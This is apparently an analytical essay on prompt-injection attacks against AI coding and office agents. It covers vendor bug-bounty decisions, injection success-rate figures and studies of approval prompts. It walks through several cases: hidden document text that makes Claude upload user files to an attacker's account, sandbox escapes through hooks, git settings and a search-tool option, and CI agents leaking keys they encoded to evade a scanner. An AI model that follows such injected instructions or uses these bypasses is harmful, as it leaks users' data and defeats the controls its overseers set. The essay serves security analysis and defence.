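In the demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions. Claude looks up the user's last conversation through its memory feature, saves it as a file in the sandbox and runs a few lines of code that use the attacker's key to upload the file. The attacker then refreshes a page in their own account and opens the file. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and the attacker could make several.

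The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time, apparently because an API key in the middle of a document looked suspicious. Disguising the key didn't help reliably, but surrounding the malicious code with harmless code did. Rehberger doesn't give a success rate.

Again, no access check failed. The network filter allowed the destination, and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service was valid. The data entered the sandbox under the user's authority and left under the attacker's, and no rule required the two accounts to belong to the same person. Rehberger proposed a sandbox that enforces this by letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This would probably inconvenience users very little, since few are likely to need Claude to upload files to a stranger's account.

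Rehberger reported the attack through the bounty platform HackerOne on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, explaining that it was a model safety issue. On 30 October the company confirmed that data exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope and said it had wrongly closed the report because of a process error. *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, SecurityWeek's article on the finding, notes that network access was on by default for certain plans.

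The mistake is understandable given Anthropic's policy that month, which excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses". A hurried reviewer could put an injection under either. Anthropic changed its decision, but both exclusions were still in the February 2026 version of the policy, and the bounty that replaced it in May kept the one for model content. The October statement is therefore the best public evidence of how Anthropic interprets that exclusion. A researcher who hijacks Claude for Chrome could cite it, although it predates the current rules and became public through Rehberger's blog.

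The upload route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released a research preview of Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same upload working in Cowork. The victim gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a file of instructions found online, in which the attacker had hidden text in white, 1-point type. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but PromptArmor also got the upload to work against Opus 4.5, which resists injection better.

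PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw Rehberger found but had not fixed it. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic responded by updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files. This reduces what a hijacked agent can take, but only checking which account receives the data would address the cause.

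### How often injections succeed

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often it succeeds, which a user would want to know before connecting a mailbox. The best public data on success rates comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their tests of a new model.

In its system card of 5 February 2026, Anthropic reported how often attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when the model operated a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. When the attacker could make 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Mythos Preview, a later model, hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives a single-attempt rate of 0.43% for computer use, about a fortieth of the Opus 4.6 figure, and one success in 148 for browser use.

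Attacks on the next generation succeeded even less often. The Decoder reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

| Model and task | Attempts | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
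| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with | VentureBeat |
| Mythos Preview, computer use | 1 | 0.43% | hugobowne |
| Mythos Preview, browser | Not stated | 0.68% without safeguards | hugobowne |
| Opus 5, browser | Not stated | 0% of 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed, so a single-attempt success rate understates the danger. Calculating the combined risk as if the attempts were independent, however, tends to overstate it. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have an 86% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The measured rate was below 86% even after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been far more resistant than others.

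Whether the attackers could adapt also matters. An early 2026 card from Anthropic lists its coding, computer-use and browser tests under "Robustness against adaptive attackers". For its browser extension, Anthropic describes an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to be effective. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but an easier one than people who invent new attacks.

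*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. According to Willison's summary, most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. People in a contest with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12.

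The result for Opus 5 is a large improvement, but the test can't rule out a small risk. A model that attackers could hijack in 2% of scenarios would have about a 7% chance of passing all 129. The safeguards may also explain part of the improvement. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.8, which Anthropic also tested in 129 browser environments, had a hijack rate of 31% before safeguards engaged.

Comparing vendors is harder. In the same survey, VentureBeat found that OpenAI reported a single score against known attacks on connectors in its card for GPT-5.5, and that Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. The older Claude models may look bad partly because Anthropic measured more.

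Even an attack with a low success rate can be useful to an attacker, because the same email can go to thousands of people. Such an attack may not be worth a researcher's time, because OpenAI's safety bounty requires a 50% success rate. Fewer real attacks will reach that rate as models improve.

### Whether a successful injection is a flaw in the product

The argument against treating injections as product flaws has four premises:

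1. Language models can't reliably separate instructions from data.
2. No patch can therefore remove the problem.
3. A hijacked agent uses only the access its user gave it, so the software has worked as designed.
4. The vendor has warned users about the risk, and they have chosen to accept it.

On this view, a security team has nothing to fix. No vendor makes the whole argument in one place, but vendors have stated each premise in writing.

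Hardly anyone disputes that models are susceptible to prompt injection. Meta calls it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", and OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. But attack success rates against Claude fell from 17.8% to below 1% within months, so susceptibility varies a lot with how a company builds its model. That supports the researchers' case as much as the vendors', because a company that ships an easily hijacked model could improve it.

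The premise about patches may be true of injection itself, but as in the inbox case, the fix doesn't have to be in the model. Willison observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks on his list, usually by closing the route through which data leaked. Anthropic had done the same. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes an injection that leaked a developer's secrets through DNS lookups. Anthropic fixed it as a high-severity vulnerability in June 2025, four months before turning away the file-upload report.

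A vendor can reply that there will always be more routes. Willison himself calls them "almost limitless", and the second Copilot CVE is evidence for this. But ordinary software also produces new bugs of old kinds every year, and developers still fix them. Ravia argues that narrower categories would help. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, but naming one variety, the stack overflow, was important in developing a defence specific to it. Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent.

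Every component of Tymshare's compiler system also worked as designed, but the billing records were lost and the company changed the system. Rehberger similarly argues that the flaw lay in the default network settings, which are a matter of design, and distinguishes safety from security: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." Anthropic still uses the "worked as designed" defence in other cases. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the company did so in 2026, when Rehberger got the coding agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts.

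The vendors' position is strongest when data could leak through the very feature the agent is meant to provide. A mail agent has to be able to send mail, sometimes to people its user has never written to, and no network filter can detect whether a forwarded message contains an itinerary or a secret.

In its documentation, Anthropic frankly warned users of the code tool that Claude could be tricked into sending their information to malicious third parties, and recommended that they watch it and stop it if it did something unexpected. It told Cowork users to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that this advice is unfair to people who aren't programmers. The objection is hard to dispute, since the suspicious action in the demonstration was a single network command to Anthropic's own address. The name "Package managers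 only" also made the setting sound safe. A warning counts for more when the user has deliberately switched on a riskier mode, and under Anthropic's bounty rules, users are responsible for the consequences of letting Claude Code accept its own edits.

The cases differ in whether the vendor could have prevented the harm by changing something outside the model while keeping the feature useful. The vendor clearly could have for Claude's file upload, and could have at two separate points for EchoLeak, so it makes sense to call both product flaws, whatever the model did. For an agent that mails a secret to a new address, an approval prompt would help but make the agent less convenient to use, so leaving it out is at least a questionable design choice. If a hidden paragraph only makes the agent's summary wrong, no change outside the model would reliably help, and the vendors' description fits.

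### Defences outside the model and what they cost

Blocking the routes by which data can leave inconveniences users less than other defences do. Reddy and Gujral compared possible defences against each step of EchoLeak. Their analysis is theoretical, since they didn't reproduce the attack, but it suggests that a strict list of places from which the browser may load images would have stopped the final leak, while labelling outside content in the model's input would not have. Users would lose some outside images and links, but most would hardly miss them.

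Restricting an agent's browsing takes away more of its usefulness. Claude's page-fetching tool has a safeguard much like the one on ChatGPT's download tool. Claude can open only exact addresses that the user has typed or that its search tool has returned (Willison, 2026). It therefore can't build an address even for a legitimate reason, such as trying the next page of a catalogue. Willison admired the design, but in July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it and got Claude to leak what it remembered about a user.

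Vendors can also keep outside content away from private data. Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant like Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it. This would have stopped EchoLeak for most questions. But an employee who asks when a delivery is due wants the supplier's email, and might not realise the assistant has ignored it. Restricting Email-Bot to trusted senders has the same drawback, and it also fails if an attacker takes over one of their accounts.

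Approval prompts let an agent keep the most functions, but they also demand the most attention from the user. Meta concedes that people may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval works poorly for background tasks because nobody is there to give it. The interruption is probably worth it for purchases and permanent deletions, which are infrequent and hard to undo, but it would be too disruptive for every web address an agent opens.

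More ambitious designs build the protection into the software around the model. Willison had seen "alarmingly little progress" against prompt injection in two and a half years of writing about it, but he made an exception for CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind. He also warned that CaMeL does not protect users who assemble their own agents from separate tools. A developer who builds one application can decide in advance which data may go where, while a user who connects a mailbox today and a shopping account next month usually makes that decision without noticing.

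## Agents on the user's own computer

A coding agent on a laptop normally runs under the user account of the person who started it. It can open whatever that person can, including private source code, saved passwords and the keys to an employer's cloud account. The operating system offers little protection, because its permissions mostly separate one user account from another, and the agent and its user share the same one.

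The companies that make local agents have therefore added their own limits. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity, a code editor built around an agent, each combine several. Besides approval prompts, they may have a list of harmless commands that run without approval. The agent may change files only in a project folder, and a sandbox can enforce this limit through the operating system, along with others such as a ban on network connections. Computer use may also be limited to a list of applications in which the agent is allowed to click and type.

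These limits matter most when the model is already doing something it shouldn't. For example, a developer might download a stranger's project and ask an agent why its tests fail, when the project's documentation contains hidden instructions. If the model follows them, only the software around it can contain the damage. Researchers have bypassed every one of these limits, mostly by exploiting ordinary programming mistakes.

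### Prompts and lists of allowed commands

An approval prompt protects users only if they can tell from it what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents harming files, gives the example of a prompt for the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the whole script run, and the prompt doesn't show what the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the harm in 31 of the reports.

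A list of allowed commands spares users from having to approve harmless ones. In Codex's command-line version, commands on this list ran without an approval prompt and outside the sandbox. One was "git show", which displays an earlier change to a project's code. Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5*, points out that this command can also write its output to a file. An attacker could use hidden instructions to get Codex to rewrite the project's git settings this way, so that git would run a program of the attacker's choosing the next time it compared two versions of the code. Developers make that comparison all the time, often to check what an agent has changed. In the same demonstration, Codex did ask for approval before running a download command, so the prompt itself worked.

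Staff at Bugcrowd, which handles bug reports for OpenAI, couldn't reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the hidden instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else would then stop the attack. OpenAI confirmed the flaw, rated it 8.6 out of 10, released a fix four weeks after the report and paid a bounty.

### Project folders and sandboxes

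In 2025, Codex had a flaw in its limit on which folders the agent could write to. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat a folder named by the model as the one where writing was allowed, even if the user had started the session somewhere else. A hijacked model could therefore gain write access outside the user's folder.

Claude Code's Linux sandbox relied on the operating system to isolate code. That isolation worked correctly, but sandboxed code could still arrange for commands to run outside the sandbox. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber describe the flaw in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*. A settings file in the project folder can contain "hooks", commands that Claude Code runs automatically when a session starts. The sandbox made this file read-only, but only if the file already existed, and in most projects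 it doesn't. Code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook. The next time the user started Claude Code, the hook ran outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in 16 days and paid a bounty. Kalendarov and colleagues reported a similar problem in Google's Gemini CLI, whose sandbox could write to the user's main settings folder and read the login token stored there. Google had neither fixed the problem nor announced a decision when the researchers published 90 days later.

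In February 2026, the Zero Day Initiative reported an escape from a Codex sandbox for running JavaScript. The attack began when a user had Codex process a repository containing malicious code. *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the escape to a lack of proper isolation and gives few other technical details.

OpenAI rejected the report as outside the scope of its bounty. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it wasn't accepting any reward and asked when a fix would come. OpenAI then said the vulnerability was not in the default Codex product surface. This may mean that users had to switch on the JavaScript environment themselves, which would reduce the number of people at risk, but anyone who did so presumably expected the sandbox to work. A bounty's scope determines what a company will pay for, and it is a poor reason to leave a reproduced sandbox escape unfixed.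 The Zero Day Initiative published its advisory on 28 April, and the only remedy it could offer was to use Codex less.

OpenAI has acted differently in other cases. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw from a hacking contest. Opening a malicious folder was enough to run an attacker's code. OpenAI issued an update, and the flaw received a CVE.

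### Antigravity's search tool

Antigravity's strictest setting, which the researchers who bypassed it call Secure Mode, restricts network access, prevents the agent from writing outside the project folder and runs its commands in a sandbox. The agent has a built-in tool for finding files by name, which the software didn't count as a command. The search ran before Secure Mode checked anything.

That was dangerous because the tool could do more than search. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* that the tool passed the model's search pattern straight to a search program called fd. Like many such programs, fd treats text that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options runs a chosen program on every file it finds. The attacker's instructions first had the agent create a file containing commands, which it was allowed to do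 anywhere in the project. They then had it "search" for that file, with this option in place of the pattern.

The hijacked model supplied the bad pattern, but the rest is an old kind of bug in which software treats data as a command. Unlike prompt injection, it can be fixed completely, by putting a marker before the pattern to show that no more options follow, which Antigravity hadn't done. Lisichkin reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, and Google fixed it on 28 February and paid a bounty in March.

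### Finder and the list of approved applications

When Claude Code operates a Mac's screen, the user approves each application separately for the session. The approval screen warns that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file, and that approving a terminal gives Claude Code full command access. A click can bring a different application to the front, so the software has to check both the application under the pointer and the one that will receive the next keystroke.

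Jha, in *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS*, found that both checks let Finder through without looking at the list of approved applications. This exemption was probably meant to allow harmless clicks on the desktop, which Finder draws, but it covered everything else Finder does as well. In the demonstration, the user had approved one harmless test application. The agent clicked on the desktop, used Finder to go to a folder the attacker had prepared, and opened a file there, which macOS handed to Terminal to run. All eleven actions went through, although the user had approved neither Finder nor Terminal. A second test application that the user hadn't approved was blocked, so the list was working for ordinary programs.

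An attacker would still have needed to steer the model, for example with text on a web page in the approved application. Anthropic confirmed the report on the day it arrived, 24 July 2026, rated its severity high, paid a bounty and fixed the flaw in August. The case was easy to judge because Anthropic had told users exactly what the list was for. The agent had acted on an application the user had never approved, and it made no difference whether a hidden instruction or a misunderstanding had caused this.

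### What an approval prompt is worth

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users could have an approval rate this high, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some things, although people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

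Anthropic also tested the question directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

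The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result while promoting an automatic replacement for prompts. Two academic studies found better judgement than that result showed, but it was still far from good.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each decide whether to allow 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only the totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a user who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse. Some volunteers saw a prompt showing only the last step, and others saw a statement of what the whole sequence would do.

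In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved or denied every action. Another first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

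| Study and type of prompt | Reviewers | Unsafe or excessive requests | Share the reviewers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 | Half | 75.8% |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, prompts under the user's own rules | 35 | Depended on the rules | 33.2% |

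People did much better when a large share of what they saw was unsafe. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause, but the decline within Anthropic's sessions is consistent with that explanation. A developer's ordinary day, with one bad request among dozens or hundreds of good ones, is closer to Anthropic's experiment than to either of the others.

More informative prompts helped, but the volunteers who saw the consequences also refused more harmless requests and took a median of 33 seconds to decide, twice as long as those with the conventional prompt. A developer who faces a hundred prompts a day won't spend half a minute on each. Most of the improvement came from having more facts. A plain log of the same facts in chronological order did nearly as well as the statement of consequences, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

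People who set rules in Yan's study approved about two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw, while those who had to decide on everything approved 40%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. The comparison is imperfect because they saw prompts only in categories they had left open. Not every approval was a mistake. All 31 rule-writers who got the question let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't call for but many travellers would welcome. The decision by 17 out of 29 to let it permanently delete an old timesheet is harder to justify.

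Many people avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. In the study of harmed files, automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than growing trust. A vendor that uses past clicks to infer what users prefer may therefore mistake fatigue for preference.

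Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, sends risky actions to a classifier instead of the user. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It does worse on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said, such as "clean up", as permission. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who review every action carefully.

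Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models in auto mode against hidden instructions. None of the 720 attacks on each model succeeded. With permission checks bypassed and no extra safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The test therefore shows very little about what auto mode's classifier adds, because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own.

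The best available estimate is that approval prompts stop between one in twenty and one in six dangerous commands during a long coding session, which is too few for a main defence. They probably work far better for rare decisions, when the user hasn't just clicked "approve" fifty times.

Bug bounty programmes can count a way around a permission prompt as a vulnerability, but they treat a user who clicks through the prompt as having consented. A prompt that rarely stops an attack can therefore still shift responsibility for the attack from the vendor to the user.

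### When the vendor holds the user responsible

Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking. It can then change any file in the current folder, and Anthropic acknowledges in its bounty rules of May 2026 that other software on the machine may then execute some of these files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who enabled the mode, not a vulnerability.

The argument's main point is sound. A coding agent exists to write files that will later run. If a developer accepts all its edits without reading them and then runs the program, a malicious line in the program will run too, and Anthropic couldn't prevent that without making the mode useless.

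However, some files run without anybody deciding to run them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes escapes from Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load. A user who agrees to "accept edits" is unlikely to think of that as permission to start programs.

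Vendors have treated several such cases as flaws. Anthropic paid for the settings file that started a hook, and OpenAI paid for the rewritten git settings. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Cursor fixed a similar hook and the flaw received a CVE. These attacks got round a sandbox or an approval step, whereas Anthropic's note concerns a user who has switched approval off. This difference matters, but it doesn't settle who should protect the files that start programs automatically. The argument that users are responsible holds for ordinary code but is weak for these files, because there are few of them and a vendor could require approval for changes to them alone while the agent goes on editing source code freely.

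It has also become weaker since Anthropic wrote it. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Users who have never changed their settings haven't enabled auto mode, so a rule about "the user that enables" a mode doesn't fit them. The May rules don't mention auto mode. In Anthropic's first description of auto mode, the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project folder, because users can review them with version control software such as git. Review through git is an imperfect safeguard, because in the Codex attack the developer's own review set off the malicious program.

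### When the vendor already knows

Google released its code editor Antigravity in November 2025, and researchers began reporting flaws within days. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* demonstrates five, including that Antigravity never asked for approval before using a connected MCP tool. Rehberger, who wrote it, had reported some of the five to the makers of Windsurf, another code editor, in May 2025. Google later licensed Windsurf's code for about $2.4 billion and built Antigravity on it.

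Google responded by publishing a list of known issues, which covered data theft and code execution through prompt injection (Willison, 2025, *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*). Google said it was working on fixes, and it paid no reward for reports of known issues.

Such a list is reasonable in that a company owes nobody for reporting a flaw it has already found itself. But the category "data theft through prompt injection" can cover many separate mistakes. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack that combined several. Antigravity's file reader blocked the agent from opening a file of passwords that the user had excluded, so the agent printed the file through the terminal instead. It then sent the contents to a website where anyone can set up an address and see what is sent there. That website was on Antigravity's default list of permitted domains, and an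 engineer could quickly remove it without waiting for a general solution to prompt injection.

PromptArmor didn't report any of this privately, because Google had already said it knew of the risk. PromptArmor also found three other ways to steal data. A broad list of known issues therefore has a drawback for the vendor, because researchers who expect nothing for their work may publish before telling the vendor or not bother to write up the details.

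Google later applied its list more narrowly than it was written. In March 2026, four months after Willison described the list, Google paid for the search-tool attack, even though it ran code through prompt injection, which the list covered in general terms. Lisichkin had found that one tool skipped one named protection. The Next Web reports that Google accepted two further findings from Lisichkin's company as valid, but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit, and didn't fix them. Both required a developer to trust a malicious repository, which is not unusual for someone who works with other people's code.

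Anthropic gives a milder version of the same reason for closing some reports. It is working on a general fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt for commands. It still welcomes reports of these bypasses, but will probably close a report as a duplicate if the fix would cover it. This lets Anthropic keep receiving information, but researchers can't tell beforehand whether the fix would cover their finding.

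A vendor can reasonably refuse to pay twice for the same faulty check because it is already known, but that doesn't justify rejecting a report of a new faulty check that leads to a familiar kind of harm. A list of known issues would be more convincing if it named the specific weakness and the date by which the vendor expected to fix it. Without a date, the vendor can keep refusing to pay for as long as it leaves the problem unfixed.

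### Claude's desktop extensions

Users can install extensions in Anthropic's desktop app with one click. These extensions are MCP servers that run on the user's computer, outside any sandbox, and some can execute commands there. In February 2026 the security company LayerX described an attack through Google Calendar in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event, titled "Task Management", contained instructions to download a project from the internet and run its build file. LayerX reports that Claude did so through an extension called Desktop Commander, without asking for confirmation.

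Anthropic declined to fix this because it "falls outside our current threat model", meaning that it is not among the attacks the product should withstand. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company's reasons were that the extensions are local development tools, that users choose which to install, and that the attack works only if the user has allowed the extensions to run without prompts. A spokesperson compared installing an extension to installing any other third-party software.

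LayerX objects that no legitimate task requires sending calendar text automatically to a tool that runs code, at least not without the user's informed consent. Its researcher Roy Paz also complains that AI companies encourage people to give their tools deep access and then disclaim responsibility for the result.

Anthropic has the better case on severity. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum score of 10, although the victim must have installed a tool that runs commands, switched off its prompts and made a vague request. But LayerX is right about the design. A user who lets an extension run commands has chosen to trust the extension, not strangers who send calendar invitations. The spokesperson's comparison to ordinary third-party software leaves out that the attack depends on the agent following instructions in the user's calendar, which ordinary software doesn't do.

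Anthropic could also change this outside the model. The app can track which tools have brought outside text into a conversation, so it could ask the user for approval again before running the next command, even if they had turned prompts off for normal work. This wouldn't stop every attack, because users don't read every prompt, but they are most likely to read rare, specific ones like this.

### MCP's local launch

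An application can connect to an MCP server over the internet or start one on the same computer. In the second case, known as stdio, the application launches the server by running a command stored in its settings. Cantina reproduces code from the official Python and TypeScript software kits that runs whatever command the settings contain.

In 2026 OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. Many products let people enter those settings through a web page, and in some of them a stranger could enter any command and the server would run it. The company lists ten affected products, three of which had patches, and says it ran commands on six live platforms. It asked Anthropic to make the official kits run only commands from an approved list or a fixed description of the server. By OX's account, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected"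 and said checking the input was the developer's job.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position. A malicious server running on the user's machine can already execute code there because somebody started it. The SDKs don't protect the client and server from each other, and the policy states that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". A report is still in scope if an attacker can reach the faulty code remotely or use it to escape a sandbox.

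The vendor's argument is stronger here. The function exists to start programs, and it becomes dangerous when an application lets strangers choose which program to start. Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server in response, also finds that the technical problem is narrower than the headline suggests. OX's figure of 150 million is for downloads of the kits, and most of those copies may never pass a stranger's text to that function.

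The proposed remedy can also fail. Upsonic, one of the ten products OX named, already had a list of allowed commands, but the researchers got past it by adding arguments to an allowed command. Codex's list had failed in the same way with "git show".

OX has a point about defaults. When ten products make the same mistake, the kit they share has probably made it too easy, and adding a clear warning or a safer second function would take little work. That is a reason to design the kits better, but most of the vulnerabilities belong to the products. Windsurf is the clearest example. According to OX, hidden instructions could make its agent launch an attacker's command without the user doing anything. The user hadn't chosen to run such a server, so Windsurf can't be defended on the grounds that somebody started it deliberately. It should have required approval before launching it.

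## Agents in build pipelines

Coding agents also run on unattended machines. Many software projects start one automatically whenever a stranger reports a bug or proposes a change, and the same automated system may store the keys for publishing the project's software.

### What a pipeline does and which keys it holds

A project's code usually sits in a repository on a site such as GitHub. Anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public message that reports a bug or asks for a feature. They can also open a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. The project's maintainers decide what to accept.

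Maintainers automate much of their routine work with workflows, which are files that list steps and the events that trigger them. For example, when someone opens a pull request, GitHub can start a temporary machine called a runner, copy the code onto it and run the project's tests. Another workflow might package the code every night and upload it to npm, a public registry from which developers install JavaScript software. These workflows make up the build pipeline.

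The registry accepts an upload only with the project's publishing key, so the maintainers store that key with GitHub, which passes it to the runner when a release is due. A runner may also receive a token for the repository, cloud credentials and keys for outside services, such as the one that provides the agent's model (Microsoft, 2026). Anyone who steals the publishing key can release software under the project's name to everyone who installs or updates the project's software.

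An ordinary workflow follows the same steps whatever an issue says, but an agent that sorts bug reports decides what to do by reading text that a stranger wrote. In the hotel example, the attacker had to wait for a user to ask about the page. Here, the attacker can start the agent by opening an issue. The agent runs without approval prompts because nobody is there to answer them.

Microsoft found injection attempts in public repositories, including one in an HTML comment, which GitHub hides from readers but the model still receives.

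### Three agents that gave away their keys

Security researcher Aonan Guan showed that agents from three vendors had this exposure. Guan published the findings on 15 April 2026 under the name "Comment and Control", and ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces the write-up.

The first agent was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It copied the title of each pull request straight into Claude's prompt and put no limits on the commands Claude could run. Guan used a title to tell Claude to list the running programs along with their environment variables, which included the project's Anthropic key and its GitHub token. Claude reported the result as a "security finding", and the tool posted it as a public comment on the pull request. The same output went into the run's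 log, where an attacker could have collected it with much less risk of being noticed.

Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then attacked Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers issues. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, they added a fake section of "trusted content" after the real text of an issue. Gemini then posted its own key in a public comment.

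GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three defences around the model. It removed sensitive variables from the environment in which Copilot ran commands, scanned Copilot's changes for anything that looked like a key, and blocked connections to unapproved sites. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment inside an innocent-looking issue, which a maintainer had to assign to Copilot. The keys had been removed from the environment of Copilot's own commands, but those commands could list other programs on the runner, along with the keys those programs still had. Copilot encoded the list, so the scanner didn't detect the keys, and saved it as a file in a pull request. The network filter allowed this because the file went to GitHub itself.

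These attacks don't work on every project that uses an agent. By default, GitHub withholds a project's keys from workflows started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository. But some projects override that default, and the Gemini attack needed only an issue, not a pull request.

### What the vendors replied and paid

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and rated it 9.4 out of 10. It paid $100 in November, blocked the command Guan had used to list programs, and added a warning to its documentation. It also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

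GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with the Copilot code that filtered out sensitive variables, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, though it still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". Google paid $1,337, according to Guan's write-up, though The Next Web describes the amount as undisclosed.

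The Next Web reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE for these findings. Projects often pin an agent to a fixed version, so maintainers using an old one had no obvious way to learn of the risk. In August 2026, researchers presented new attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex running in the vendors' own repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic did assign a CVE to its flaw this time, after several patches.

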